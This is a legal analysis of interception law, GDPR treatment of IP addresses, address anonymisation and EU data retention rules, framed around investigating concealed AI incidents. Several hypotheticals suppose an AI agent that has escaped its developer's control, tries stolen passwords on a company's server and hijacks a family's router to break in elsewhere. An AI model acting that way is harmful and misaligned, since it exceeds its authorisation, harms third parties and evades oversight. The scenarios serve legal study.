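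The plural "users" also suggests that one party's agreement isn't enough to let an outsider listen. Article 5 permits the technical storage needed to deliver a message, and some recording of business transactions as evidence. It contains no research exception, though member states can pass laws restricting confidentiality for purposes such as national security and the investigation of crime. National law also sets the penalties. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed regulation to replace the directive.

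A honeypot's owner is again in a stronger legal position than someone tapping a link, because Article 5 restricts people other than the users. Data protection law still applies to the honeypot's log.

British law is closer to the American model. Under section 3 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, intercepting a communication in the UK without lawful authority is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. Interception means making content available to someone other than the sender or intended recipient while the message is in transit or stored on the system. Cormack drew much the same line in his 2005 talk, classing looking at headers as monitoring and seeing content as interception. An outsider may intercept if the sender and recipient both consent, but one party's consent generally isn't enough without official authorisation.

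The Act is more lenient about private networks. A person with the right to control a private network, such as a company's internal one, doesn't commit the offence by intercepting messages on it or letting somebody else do so, though the people affected may be able to sue. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 also applies to Wi-Fi. It makes it an offence to use radio equipment without authority to find out the contents, sender or addressee of a message meant for others, so someone in Britain who monitors other people's traffic on a café's Wi-Fi can commit this offence even if they keep only the headers.

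### When both ends are machines

Much internet traffic has no person typing at either end, and an AI system that has escaped its developer's control might exchange messages only with other software. The wording of each statute determines whether interception law protects those messages.

The UK's Act is the clearest. Its definition of a communication includes signals between persons, between a person and a thing, or "between things".

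The American definition covers any transfer of "data, or intelligence of any nature" and doesn't mention a human sender. Congress also listed a few exclusions, such as signals from tracking devices and certain electronic funds transfer information, which it would hardly have needed if the Act didn't cover machine traffic. The argument against protection rests on the word "contents". In 2012 a federal court in California held that location data that iPhones generated automatically wasn't content, because content means information that a user intended to communicate. On that reasoning, a defendant could argue that nobody intended the particular words an AI agent sent.

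That comparison seems weak because the location data was a by-product of using a phone, while an agent's request to a server is the message itself. A person or company has usually set the task that led to the request. A court would also have to consider that if messages without a human author had no protection, anyone could tap the link between a hospital monitor and the computer that stores its readings.

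Under the American definitions, a "person" is an individual or an organisation, so an AI agent probably can't give consent itself, and whoever runs the agent or the machine it contacts would have to give it. The EU's ePrivacy Directive defines a user as a natural person, which leaves it unclear whose consent Article 5 requires when two programs exchange data. The introductory text of the abandoned regulation would have extended confidentiality to machine-to-machine communications. Until a court rules otherwise, an observer should assume that such traffic has the same protection as any other, particularly since nobody can reliably tell from encrypted packets whether a human is involved.

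### One connection, four observers

Suppose a student runs an AI agent on a laptop in a campus café with open Wi-Fi. Without her knowledge, the agent connects to a small company's server and tries stolen passwords. The encrypted connection passes through the university's gateway and then an internet provider.

| Observer | What they can see | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that owns the server | Everything the agent sends it, and the university's shared IP address | May record all of it as a party | May record it as the recipient, subject to data protection law |
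| The internet provider | The addresses, timing and volume, and usually the site's name | May record traffic data to run its service or prevent abuse; payloads only where necessary for its service or to protect itself | EU: only as needed for the service, or with consent or legal authority. UK: similar for content |
| A researcher at the campus gateway | The same, and possibly the laptop's internal address | Needs to work for the university on protecting its network, or to have valid consent | EU: needs users' consent or legal authority if Article 5 covers the network. UK: no offence if the university controls the network and agrees, but users may sue |
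| A stranger on the Wi-Fi | The same, and the laptop's hardware address | Uncertain for headers; risky for payloads | EU: needs users' consent if Article 5 covers the network. UK: an offence even for the sender or addressee |

*Innovatio* doesn't help the stranger much, because that decision concerned messages anyone could read with a cheap adapter, while the agent's connection has its own encryption on top of the open Wi-Fi. The stranger takes the greatest legal risk of the four and learns only that a laptop contacted a company.

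The company can see the attempted passwords but can't tell whose laptop sent them, because the university's users share an address. The university can probably identify the laptop from its own records if it knows the exact time. An independent observer would do best to start by asking the company for its log of the attack and persuading it to send the time and address to the university's security staff, which wouldn't require anyone to intercept anything.

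## When is an IP address personal data, and what does the GDPR then require?

In the café example, the university can learn more about the student from the entry in the attacked company's log than the company can, because only the university can trace the entry to her laptop. EU data protection law takes account of such differences.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It places duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, and this can be a group of five volunteers. Purely personal or household activities are exempt, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) refused that exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A network telescope run from a spare room that records strangers' packets would probably not be exempt either. Observers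 outside the EU may also have to comply if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it, for example by following one Paris household's IP address for weeks.

### Breyer and the missing name

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued his government for storing his IP address after he visited its websites. Most of the sites kept logs to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers. Each entry held the page visited, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address. Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning his internet provider assigned him a new one for each connection. Only the provider knew who had been using it.

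German scholars disagreed about whether such addresses are personal data. On the "objective" view, an address is personal data for everyone if anyone can identify the user. On the "relative" view, it can be personal data for the internet provider but not for a website that has no realistic way to learn the user's name.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU treated a visitor's IP address as personal data for a website's operator if the operator had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the visitor, even if others held some of the information needed. A means doesn't count if the law prohibits the identification, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law didn't let the internet provider give the visitor's name directly to the operator. But after a cyberattack the operator could go to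 the authorities, who could get the name from the provider and prosecute. The CJEU considered that route sufficient, provided the German court confirmed that it existed.

The company in the café example is in much the same position. It can report the stolen passwords to the police, who can ask the university to identify the laptop's owner. The log entry is therefore probably personal data for the company, even though thousands of people share the address. *Breyer* applied an older directive, but the GDPR keeps the same test and adds online identifiers to the list of things that can identify a person.

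### What the Court decided in EDPS v SRB

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and arranged its sale. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The agency gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could match the codes to names. Five people complained that the agency's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower EU court annulled his decision.

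The CJEU set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but courts interpret its definitions the same way as the GDPR's.

The CJEU rejected the supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone because somebody holds the key. The comments remained personal data for the agency, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in another way, such as by checking the comments against other sources. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as confirming that whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

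A controller can't escape the law by giving impersonal data to someone who can reasonably identify the people concerned, because the CJEU treats that data as personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the controller too.

The agency still lost on the duty to inform. A controller that collects data from people must tell them, at the time, who may receive it. The CJEU held that identifiability has to be judged at the moment of collection and from the controller's point of view, because people need to know the possible recipients when they decide whether to hand over their data. The agency should therefore have mentioned Deloitte even if Deloitte could never have identified anyone. Likewise, an observer who plans to scramble the addresses before sharing them must still disclose the sharing. The Court sent the agency's remaining argument back to the lower court.

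### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the new paragraph would have stated that information isn't necessarily personal data for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person".

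The proposal went further than the Court on one point. Information would not have become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. If a telescope owner who cannot identify anyone gives raw addresses to an internet provider, she is handling personal data under the *SRB* judgment, but would not have been under the proposal.

The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, objected in a joint opinion. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. When governments dropped the new definition from an early draft, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the decision in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market, a law and economics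 blog that had supported the Commission, criticized it in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), complaining that the remaining reforms had mostly moved into explanatory recitals, which lack the main text's binding force, and into guidance from the Board, which would gain power.

The Council, where the member states' governments meet, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would keep the present definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but the German objections he describes concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

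The Council and the European Parliament can't begin negotiations until Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date may be optimistic. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026). In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. The present definition applies in the meantime.

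This dispute matters less to observers than to companies, because the Court's relative test applies with or without an amendment. But observers lack a clear standard for how thoroughly to scramble a log, which the Board's guidance might provide.

### Finding a legal basis and keeping less

A controller needs one of six legal bases for using personal data. Consent is impracticable for most measurement, and a basis for protecting someone's vital interests is meant for emergencies. Public universities often rely on a task in the public interest. A private observer will usually need Article 6(1)(f), on legitimate interests, which has three requirements:

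1. The observer, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the work.
2. The work can't reasonably be done with less personal data.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

Recital 49 helps with the first requirement by recognising a legitimate interest in using data as far as strictly necessary and proportionate for network security. It lists public authorities, CSIRTs, communications providers and suppliers of security products and services, and five volunteers don't clearly belong to any of those groups. But a recital can't narrow the article it explains, and the CJEU held in 2024 that a lawful interest can be legitimate even if no statute recognises it.

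On a strict reading, German law forbade websites to keep visitors' IP addresses after a visit, even if they did so to protect their general operation. In *Breyer*, the CJEU held that a country can't impose such a ban without letting anyone weigh the interests in the particular case. But the German websites were protecting themselves. Volunteers who want to expose attacks on other people would have to rely on the interests of the victims and the public, and explain why the victims can't expose the attacks themselves.

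The third requirement depends heavily on what the observer records. An entry in a network telescope's log shows that some device sent a stray packet, while a recording of a busy link can show what thousands of people were reading. If the data reveals someone's health, religion or political opinions, Article 9 also applies, and a legitimate interest is not enough.

The duty of minimisation limits a controller to the data its purpose requires. A telescope owner counting scanners can usually discard the payloads and keep the source address, time and port. After investigating an attack, she should delete the address or make it less precise. She also can't freely reuse the log for an unrelated purpose, such as finding out which neighbours have infected cameras.

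### Telling people who don't know they are in the log

The rules on notifying people depend on where their data came from. Article 14 applies when the data came from a source other than the person it is about, such as a log that a victim gives the volunteers. The controller need not inform people if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, or if it would seriously impair the purpose of the work. The controller must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information on a website. The volunteers could therefore study the victim's log without contacting the person behind every address, and could delay a notice that would warn the attacker.

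Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the people themselves, and it has no such exception. European regulators' guidance on transparency says this includes data collected by observation as well as data people knowingly provide. The guidance lists network equipment as an example, so Article 13 may apply to telescopes and honeypots. In December 2025 the CJEU applied Article 13 to ticket inspectors' body cameras. The judges accepted notice in layers, with the most important information on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find.

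A telescope's owner has no direct way to show a notice to the people whose traffic it records. The owner can publish a page that explains the recording and lists the kinds of organisation that may receive the data, and can link the telescope's addresses to that page. The GDPR doesn't require controllers to collect extra data to identify people just so that they can comply with its other rules. A public page should therefore be enough for most telescopes, though few if any courts have tested this. The Brussels Times reports that the Council's draft would add exemptions for scientific research and simplify some low-risk notices, which may make compliance easier.

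### Researchers and journalists

Article 89 allows special rules for scientific research if researchers use safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and use anonymous data whenever it would serve their purpose. They can then reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it longer, and refuse to delete it if deletion would seriously impair the research. National law may exempt them from further duties, such as giving people access to their data. They still need a legal basis. The GDPR's concept of research is broad and includes privately funded work, so researchers don't have to belong to a university, but a group with a written method and outside review will find it much easier to claim these rules than one that is only investigating a suspicion.

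Volunteers who want to expose a company may have a better claim to be journalists. Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to provide the necessary exemptions for journalism. The CJEU has interpreted journalism as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public in any medium. In 2019 it held that a man who had filmed Latvian police officers and posted the video on YouTube might qualify, even though he wasn't a professional journalist. The exemptions are in national law and vary considerably. They can release the volunteers from duties such as notifying a company's staff in advance, but they don't permit hacking or wiretapping.

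### Offences and transfers abroad

Under Article 10, private people may handle data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A honeypot log showing that an address tried 500 passwords could fall under this rule if the honeypot's owner can link the address to a person. Countries differ on whether suspicion counts, and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 expressly includes allegations. Observers can reduce the risk by recording what an address did and leaving out labels such as "criminal". Article 10 doesn't protect companies, so it doesn't stop anyone from reporting that a company's system attacked a server.

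Sending personal data out of the EU needs a separate justification. The simplest is a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covered only organisations that join a certification scheme, which most universities and volunteer groups can't do. Where no decision applies, the sender would normally sign the Commission's standard contract with the recipient and check whether the destination's laws undermine that contract.

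### Three ways to scramble an address

Most of these duties become lighter if the observer disguises the addresses, and disappear if nobody can reasonably reverse the disguise. The usual methods are truncation, keyed hashing and prefix-preserving anonymisation.

Truncation removes the end of an address. 192.0.2.77 becomes 192.0.2.0, as do the 255 other addresses that start with the same three numbers. Nobody can work out the missing number from the shortened address alone. But if one small firm holds all 256 addresses, the shortened address still identifies the firm, and anyone with a second log of the same events can match the entries by time. IPv6 addresses need more bits removed, because internet providers commonly give each household a block of addresses. Removing only the last 64 of the 128 bits can leave the part that identifies the household.

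A hash function turns an address into a code and can't run backwards. With IPv4 it doesn't need to. A computer that hashes ten million addresses a second can work through all 4.3 billion in about seven minutes, and then look up any code in the resulting list. Keyed hashing prevents this by mixing in a long secret key:

code = *H*(key, address)

Anyone who has the key can still build the list. Even after the owner destroys the key, each address keeps the same code throughout the log. Telescopes record packets without checking where they came from, so an attacker can send a few with a forged source address and an unusual sequence of ports. Once the log is published, the attacker finds that sequence, reads off the code for the forged address and can find the other packets logged from that address. Changing the key every day limits the damage to one day but prevents researchers from following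 a scanner for a week.

Keyed hashing also hides which addresses are neighbours, so researchers can't tell whether 50 scanners belong to one network. Prefix-preserving anonymisation keeps this information. CAIDA uses it for its traffic recordings. If two real addresses have the same first *k* bits and then differ, so do their replacements. The software goes through the address one bit at a time and decides whether to flip each bit using a secret key and the bits before it:

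new bit *i* = old bit *i* ⊕ *F*(key, old bits 1 to *i* − 1)

The symbol ⊕ means that the bit flips if *F* gives 1 and stays the same if *F* gives 0. Two addresses that begin with the same bits therefore go through the same flips up to and including the first bit where they differ.

The weakness is that one exposed address partly reveals others near it. Suppose 192.0.2.10 becomes 87.141.60.203 and 192.0.2.77 becomes 87.141.60.148. An attacker who has discovered the first replacement's real address, perhaps with forged packets, can see that the two replacements share their first 25 bits and differ at the 26th. The real addresses must do the same, so the attacker learns the first 26 bits of the other address. That leaves only 64 possibilities, from 192.0.2.64 to 192.0.2.127. With a few more exposed addresses nearby, the attacker could narrow these to one.

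### One telescope log, three recipients

Suppose the five volunteers run a small telescope in the EU and record the source address, time and port of every packet. They want to warn an internet provider about infected customers, help a university study scanning, and publish statistics.

The log is probably personal data for the volunteers, because they could report an attack to the police, as the German websites could in *Breyer*. The volunteers' case is less clear, since a stray packet may not be evidence of a crime. But they can't sort the log before collecting it, so they should treat all of it as personal data. Their public notice should mention internet providers and universities from the first day.

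| Recipient | What it receives | Personal data for the recipient? | What the volunteers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Raw addresses and exact times | Yes, for its own customers | Send only the lines with that provider's addresses; rely on the interest in network security |
| University | Keyed codes, with the volunteers keeping the key | Perhaps not, if it can't undo the codes or match the log to other data | Round the times; change the key daily; forbid re-identification by contract |
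| The public | Daily counts for each port | Almost certainly not | Merge or leave out very small counts |

The internet provider can look up its own customers, so the addresses are personal data for the provider. Under the *SRB* judgment, sending them to the provider would make them personal data for the volunteers too, even if they weren't already. The volunteers and the provider both have good reasons for the transfer, because recital 49 names communications providers and the customers benefit from learning that their devices are infected.

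The university's position depends on what other data it has. If it runs its own telescope, it may see the same scanner probing the same ports at the same second, and so recover the address without the key. It would still have to link that address to a person. The volunteers' position is clearer. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, points out in its commentary on *SRB* that the holder of the key must comply with the law in full, whatever the recipient can do. The volunteers therefore need a legal basis for sharing the codes, though Privacy World argues that a merely theoretical risk of re-identification should count in favour of allowing it.

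Daily counts are safe when they combine many people. A count of 41,000 addresses that tried port 22 on Tuesday identifies nobody, but a count of one for a village's only internet provider might identify someone. Publishing the university's coded log would be much riskier, because its readers would include internet providers and anyone with a matching log.

### An address that only AI agents use

The GDPR protects living people. It doesn't cover information about a company as such, and an AI agent has no rights under it. If a company rents a server with a fixed address and only its AI agents use that address, a record of the agents' scans may not relate to any living person. These duties would then not apply when the volunteers store or publish it.

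They can't know this when the packet arrives, though. The same address might belong to a household whose router the agent has hijacked, and then the log is about the household's connection. The agent might also be working for one customer. If that customer asked it to look up a clinic, the request reveals something about the customer, and the company's account records can show who that is. A sole trader's business IP address can also identify the trader.

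Public information can settle some cases afterwards. Registers show which organisation holds an address block. OpenAI, for example, has also published separate address lists for its training crawler and for visits ChatGPT makes at a user's request. An address on the crawler's list is unlikely to reveal anything about an individual user, but one on the list for user-requested visits easily could. An undisclosed agent running on rented machines probably won't appear on any such list.

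If the volunteers mistakenly treat a company's address as personal data, they publish a notice they didn't strictly need and protect some records more carefully than necessary. The notice needn't warn the company, since it only has to describe a telescope that records all unsolicited traffic. Mistaking a family's address for a machine's is much worse, because the volunteers may publicly accuse the family of an attack that an AI system carried out through their router. The volunteers should therefore treat every new address as personal data until they have good evidence that no individual is behind it. Even then, they should leave out the name of any engineer they believe was running the agents, because that name is personal data whoever the address belonged to.

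## How long may traffic records be kept?

In the café example, anyone tracing the attack from the company's log to the student's laptop needs the university's record of which device was using the shared address at the time. If the company notices the attack months later, the university may have deleted that record. Internet providers in the EU will often have deleted theirs, because the law requires them to erase traffic data once they no longer need it. The main exceptions are data retention laws, which require providers to keep traffic data for a set time so that the authorities can consult it. Whether anyone can later reconstruct a concealed AI incident therefore depends partly on which country's provider carried the traffic.

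### The duty to erase

Article 6 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires providers of public networks and communications services to erase traffic data or make it anonymous when they no longer need it to transmit a communication. They may keep what they need for billing until the customer can no longer dispute the bill, but a provider that charges a flat monthly fee doesn't need a record of each connection for billing. Providers may also use some traffic data to fix faults and detect fraud. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Deutsche Telekom keep customers' IP addresses for seven days for such purposes.

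Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warn that providers routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for it, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

AI developers, network telescope owners and businesses that run web servers mostly have to follow the GDPR rather than Article 6. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but it forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The victim of a break-in can therefore keep evidence while it investigates. But the GDPR doesn't oblige an AI company to keep logs that would expose it. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but many general-purpose agents aren't in that category.

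Article 15 of the ePrivacy Directive lets member states depart from the erasure rule and order retention for a limited period if this is necessary and proportionate for purposes such as national security, fighting crime, or preventing unauthorised use of a communications system. The CJEU has been ruling on the limits of this power for more than a decade.

### From one directive to a ranking of purposes

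In 2006 the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, which required every member state to make providers keep certain traffic and location data for six months to two years. For internet access, this meant the IP address a customer had used and the times they logged on and off, but not the websites they visited.

The CJEU annulled the directive in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, because it covered practically everyone in the EU, including people with no connection to any crime, and didn't adequately limit who could consult the data. National retention laws remained in place, but in 2016 the CJEU held that member states couldn't order general retention to fight crime either. They could order only targeted retention, for example of data about particular suspects or places.

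Governments kept objecting that nobody knows in advance whose data an investigation will need. In October 2020, in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the CJEU loosened its limits on retention. EPRS's *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (2025) explains that the court ranked the purposes of retention and allowed more intrusive measures for more important purposes. The table includes a change the court made in 2024.

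| Purpose | What a country may order providers to keep |
|---|---|
| National security, during a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable | All traffic and location data, for a limited but renewable period |
| Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Traffic and location data on targeted people or places; everyone's source IP addresses for a limited period |
| Crime in general | Customers' identities; since 2024, also source IP addresses under strict technical conditions |

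A source IP address can show who was behind a connection but not where the connection went.

Authorities can use retained data for a more important purpose than the one it was kept for, but not for a less important one. The CJEU confirmed this in 2022 in the case of a convicted Irish murderer, ruling that police investigating a serious crime may not consult data that providers kept only for national security. Later that year the court rejected a German law that required providers to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. Even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's life, so a short period doesn't make general retention lawful.

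The allowance for national security has proved very wide in practice. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites a scholar who accuses France of exploiting it, because the French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat since 1994. France's highest courts accept this approach, but experts disagree about whether it complies with EU law.

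### The HADOPI judgment

The 2024 change came from a dispute over illegal downloads. Organisations representing French copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people sharing films and music, and gave them to a government agency then known as HADOPI. The agency asked internet providers for the customers' names and sent out warnings. People who persisted could be prosecuted. The agency made several million automated requests a year, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI*. Sharing a film is hardly a serious crime, so under the 2020 ranking the agency seemed to have no right to use addresses that providers had kept under a retention law.

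On 30 April 2024 the CJEU allowed the system, on conditions. It reasoned that an IP address reveals little if the authorities can connect it only to a name. The danger comes from combining the address with other records, such as the sites it contacted or the places its user went. A country may therefore order general retention of source addresses to fight ordinary crime if providers keep them in "genuinely watertight" separation from other kinds of data. The court also worried that many online offences would otherwise go unpunished, because an address may be the only clue to the offender.

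The judgment should help victims of a concealed AI incident who report an attacker's IP address to the police, although only the authorities would learn the name of the customer assigned that address.

Several scholars cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal think the CJEU underestimated the intrusion. One of them, M. Rojszczak, doubts that the court gave enough weight to the authorities' ability to combine data from different sources. That seems a fair worry, since a provider can keep its own databases separate but can't control what data the police already have.

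### Szpunar's opinion on the Belgian law

Belgium's first two data retention laws failed after CJEU judgments in 2014 and 2020. Belgium adopted a third in 2022, which civil-society groups also challenged. The questions now before the CJEU in Case C-661/24 concern rules on keeping traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of a network and breaches of network security. The retention period is 12 months, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). These records could be among the most useful after an AI agent has broken into other people's computers.

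On 3 September 2026, Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion as one of the CJEU's advocates general, who propose solutions to the judges before they deliberate. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his argument. He starts from the established rule that a country must weigh the seriousness of an intrusion against the importance of its purpose. He argues that the seriousness depends on how providers store data as well as what they store. The CJEU accepted this for IP addresses in the HADOPI case, and he would extend it to all traffic and location data.

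On this view, a country could order general retention for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including ordinary crime and network abuse, if it met two main conditions:

1. Providers keep the different categories of data genuinely separate and prevent anyone from combining them throughout the retention period, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about people's private lives.
2. They keep no more than is strictly necessary.

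The Belgian law would still fail because it covers a very broad set of data without requiring the data to be separated. It also lets providers decide, in some circumstances, which data they need and whether to keep it for longer, so Szpunar finds the law neither clear nor precise enough. He adds that a national court may not keep incompatible rules in force temporarily. If the judges agree, Belgian providers could quickly lose their legal basis for keeping some of these records.

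His motive is partly practical. Under the present ranking, a provider may have to keep separate, partly overlapping collections for national security, serious crime and ordinary crime, and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft or misuse.

EDRi and the Danish digital rights group IT-Pol accept that the system has become complicated but blame the CJEU for weakening its own rules. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), writing for the two groups in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object that Szpunar would simplify the law by lowering the standard of privacy. They point out that the CJEU has always treated keeping data and consulting it as separate intrusions, so a provider that stores a person's records interferes with their rights even if nobody looks at them. They note that governments and the European Commission have argued for general retention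 to fight crime since the first case, and that the CJEU has consistently rejected this argument.

EDRi isn't neutral, because one of its members helped bring the Belgian case. But the European Data Protection Board had already said that the HADOPI reasoning can't justify wider retention of traffic and location data. The critics' argument is strongest for data such as a phone's movements, which can expose someone's private life without being combined with other data. Separation works much better for a bare list of addresses.

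Szpunar's conditions would also limit investigations of AI incidents, because investigators might be able to identify a customer but not reconstruct the incident. Suppose a victim's log shows an attack from a certain address at 03:12. A provider that keeps its data separately could say which customer had that address. But to find the other companies attacked from the same customer's connection, someone would have to combine the address with records of its destinations, which the separation is meant to prevent.

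The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and the CJEU hadn't ruled when Berthélémy and Lund published their criticism on 20 November 2026. They had reason to worry because Szpunar was also the advocate general in the HADOPI case, where he persuaded the CJEU to change course. The Irish law firm Matheson warns in *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* that a judgment that agrees with the opinion could also cause trouble for Ireland, because Irish law doesn't expressly require providers to separate categories of data.

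### The Commission's plans

The EU has had no common retention law since 2014. In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) promised to assess the impact of new rules by the end of that year. It later moved the assessment to the first quarter of 2026 and said a proposal could follow by the end of June. González Vidal and Mildebrath found in July 2026 that the assessment still hadn't appeared. They thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

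Justice ministers discussed the plans in Dublin that month. Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention, Children's Rights* reports that they gave the Commission political direction on its "forthcoming proposal". Lithuania's minister called for common minimum rules that leave countries some flexibility, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Justice's *Rita Tamašunienė*. In November, Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

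Most governments want companies to keep traffic records for around a year, and no less than six months. They also want the requirement to cover messaging services, some of which now collect hardly any traffic data. EDRi replies that the police can already use data that companies keep for business reasons.

There is little evidence that retention helps. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2020 study for the Commission in which police forces couldn't provide reliable figures on how often retained data had been decisive. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights said it had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance, but admitted that no empirical data had demonstrated this. An academic study published in 2026 found that crime fell in 11 EU countries after they introduced retention, though only after at least a year. The effect seemed to come from deterrence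 rather than arrests, so it provides little evidence on whether old records help anyone reconstruct an incident.

### The United States, Italy and countries in between

The United States has no general law requiring internet providers to keep traffic data, and no general equivalent of the EU's erasure rule, so providers can mostly decide how long to keep their records. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process, and can renew the request for another 90 days.

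Private litigation can also prevent deletion. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright. The victim of an AI break-in could trigger the same duty by promptly telling the company that it intends to sue, though this would reveal the victim's suspicions.

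Italy has perhaps the most extensive retention regime in the EU. The ordinary retention periods are 24 months for telephone traffic data and 12 months for internet traffic data, but investigators of terrorism and organised crime can ask for data up to 72 months old. Providers can't know in advance whose data such an investigation will need, so in effect they have to keep everybody's for six years. The Italian data protection authority considers this disproportionate, but the country's highest ordinary court has repeatedly upheld it. The court reasons that the period is limited and that judges control access, which is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's rule that safeguards on access can't make up for excessive retention.

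Many countries also have a "quick freeze", an order to a provider to preserve data it already holds. Privacy groups prefer this to general retention because it affects far fewer people, but it can't recover anything the provider has already erased. The European entries in the table come from Mildebrath and González Vidal.

| Country | How long providers must keep internet traffic data | How long authorities can freeze existing data |
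|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty | 90 days, renewable for another 90 |
| Germany | No duty in force | No specific mechanism in force |
| Austria | No duty | 12 months |
| Slovenia | No duty | 30 days, extendable to 60 |
| Spain | 12 months | 90 days, extendable by another 90 |
| Italy | 12 months; 72 in effect | 90 days, extendable to six months |

Germany's entries may soon change. Its government has proposed that internet access providers keep source IP addresses and certain port numbers for three months, and that some other data be subject to a quick freeze of up to three months. Port numbers help distinguish customers, because many of them often share one IPv4 address. DFN (2026), which runs the network connecting German universities, asked in a headline whether this third attempt would succeed, since two earlier German retention laws had failed in court.

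### An incident suspected 90 days later

Suppose that on 1 March an AI agent hijacks a family's router in the EU and uses it to break into a small firm's server. The firm notices on 30 May, 90 days later, and shows the five volunteers its log, which contains the router's IP address and the exact time of the break-in. The volunteers want to know whose connection was used, which other machines the router contacted, and where the agent's instructions came from.

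The family's internet provider might have that information. The table shows what would remain if the provider kept records for each of three periods and then erased them.

| Storage period | Records of 1 March | Earliest records left on 30 May | What they could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Erased on 31 March | 30 April | Nothing about the break-in |
| Six months | Available until 1 September | 30 November | The customer's identity, and any contacts the provider recorded since November |
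| One year | Available until 1 March next year | 30 May last year | The same, with six more months of possible preparation |

Under a 30-day retention period, the provider would have erased the records two months before anyone suspected anything. The investigation would then depend on copies that someone made for another reason, such as the firm's own log. Under the German proposal, the provider would erase the address record around 1 June, leaving the police about two days to request it.

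If the retention period is six months or a year, the provider can probably still identify the family. It may not have anything else, because retention laws often cover only the customer's address, and providers don't necessarily keep flow records for as long. If the agent spent the previous autumn looking for routers to hijack, a provider with a six-month period has already erased most of the evidence, and it erases another day's evidence each day the volunteers wait.

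Police seldom need records more than six months old. When the Commission evaluated the old directive in 2011, figures from member states suggested that about 70% of the data was at most three months old when police first asked for it, and about 90% at most six. But cybercrime often comes to light later, and a company that conceals an incident may delay its discovery further.

The volunteers have no right to consult any of the provider's records, however long it keeps them. Article 6 limits access within the provider to staff who need the data for tasks such as billing, managing traffic and detecting fraud. The police generally need approval from a court or independent body before they see traffic and location data, and in many countries the suspected crime must be serious. Some countries allow access for less serious crimes if they were committed through communications networks. France, for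 example, requires only that the offence carry at least a year in prison. EU law doesn't let the police use data that the provider kept solely for national security to investigate an ordinary hacking case.

AI agents may also pose a difficulty of their own, because hacking offences normally require intent and perhaps nobody intended an agent to break in. The police can start by treating the intruder as an unknown person, but a company that wanted to keep the records from them could argue that there was no crime to investigate.

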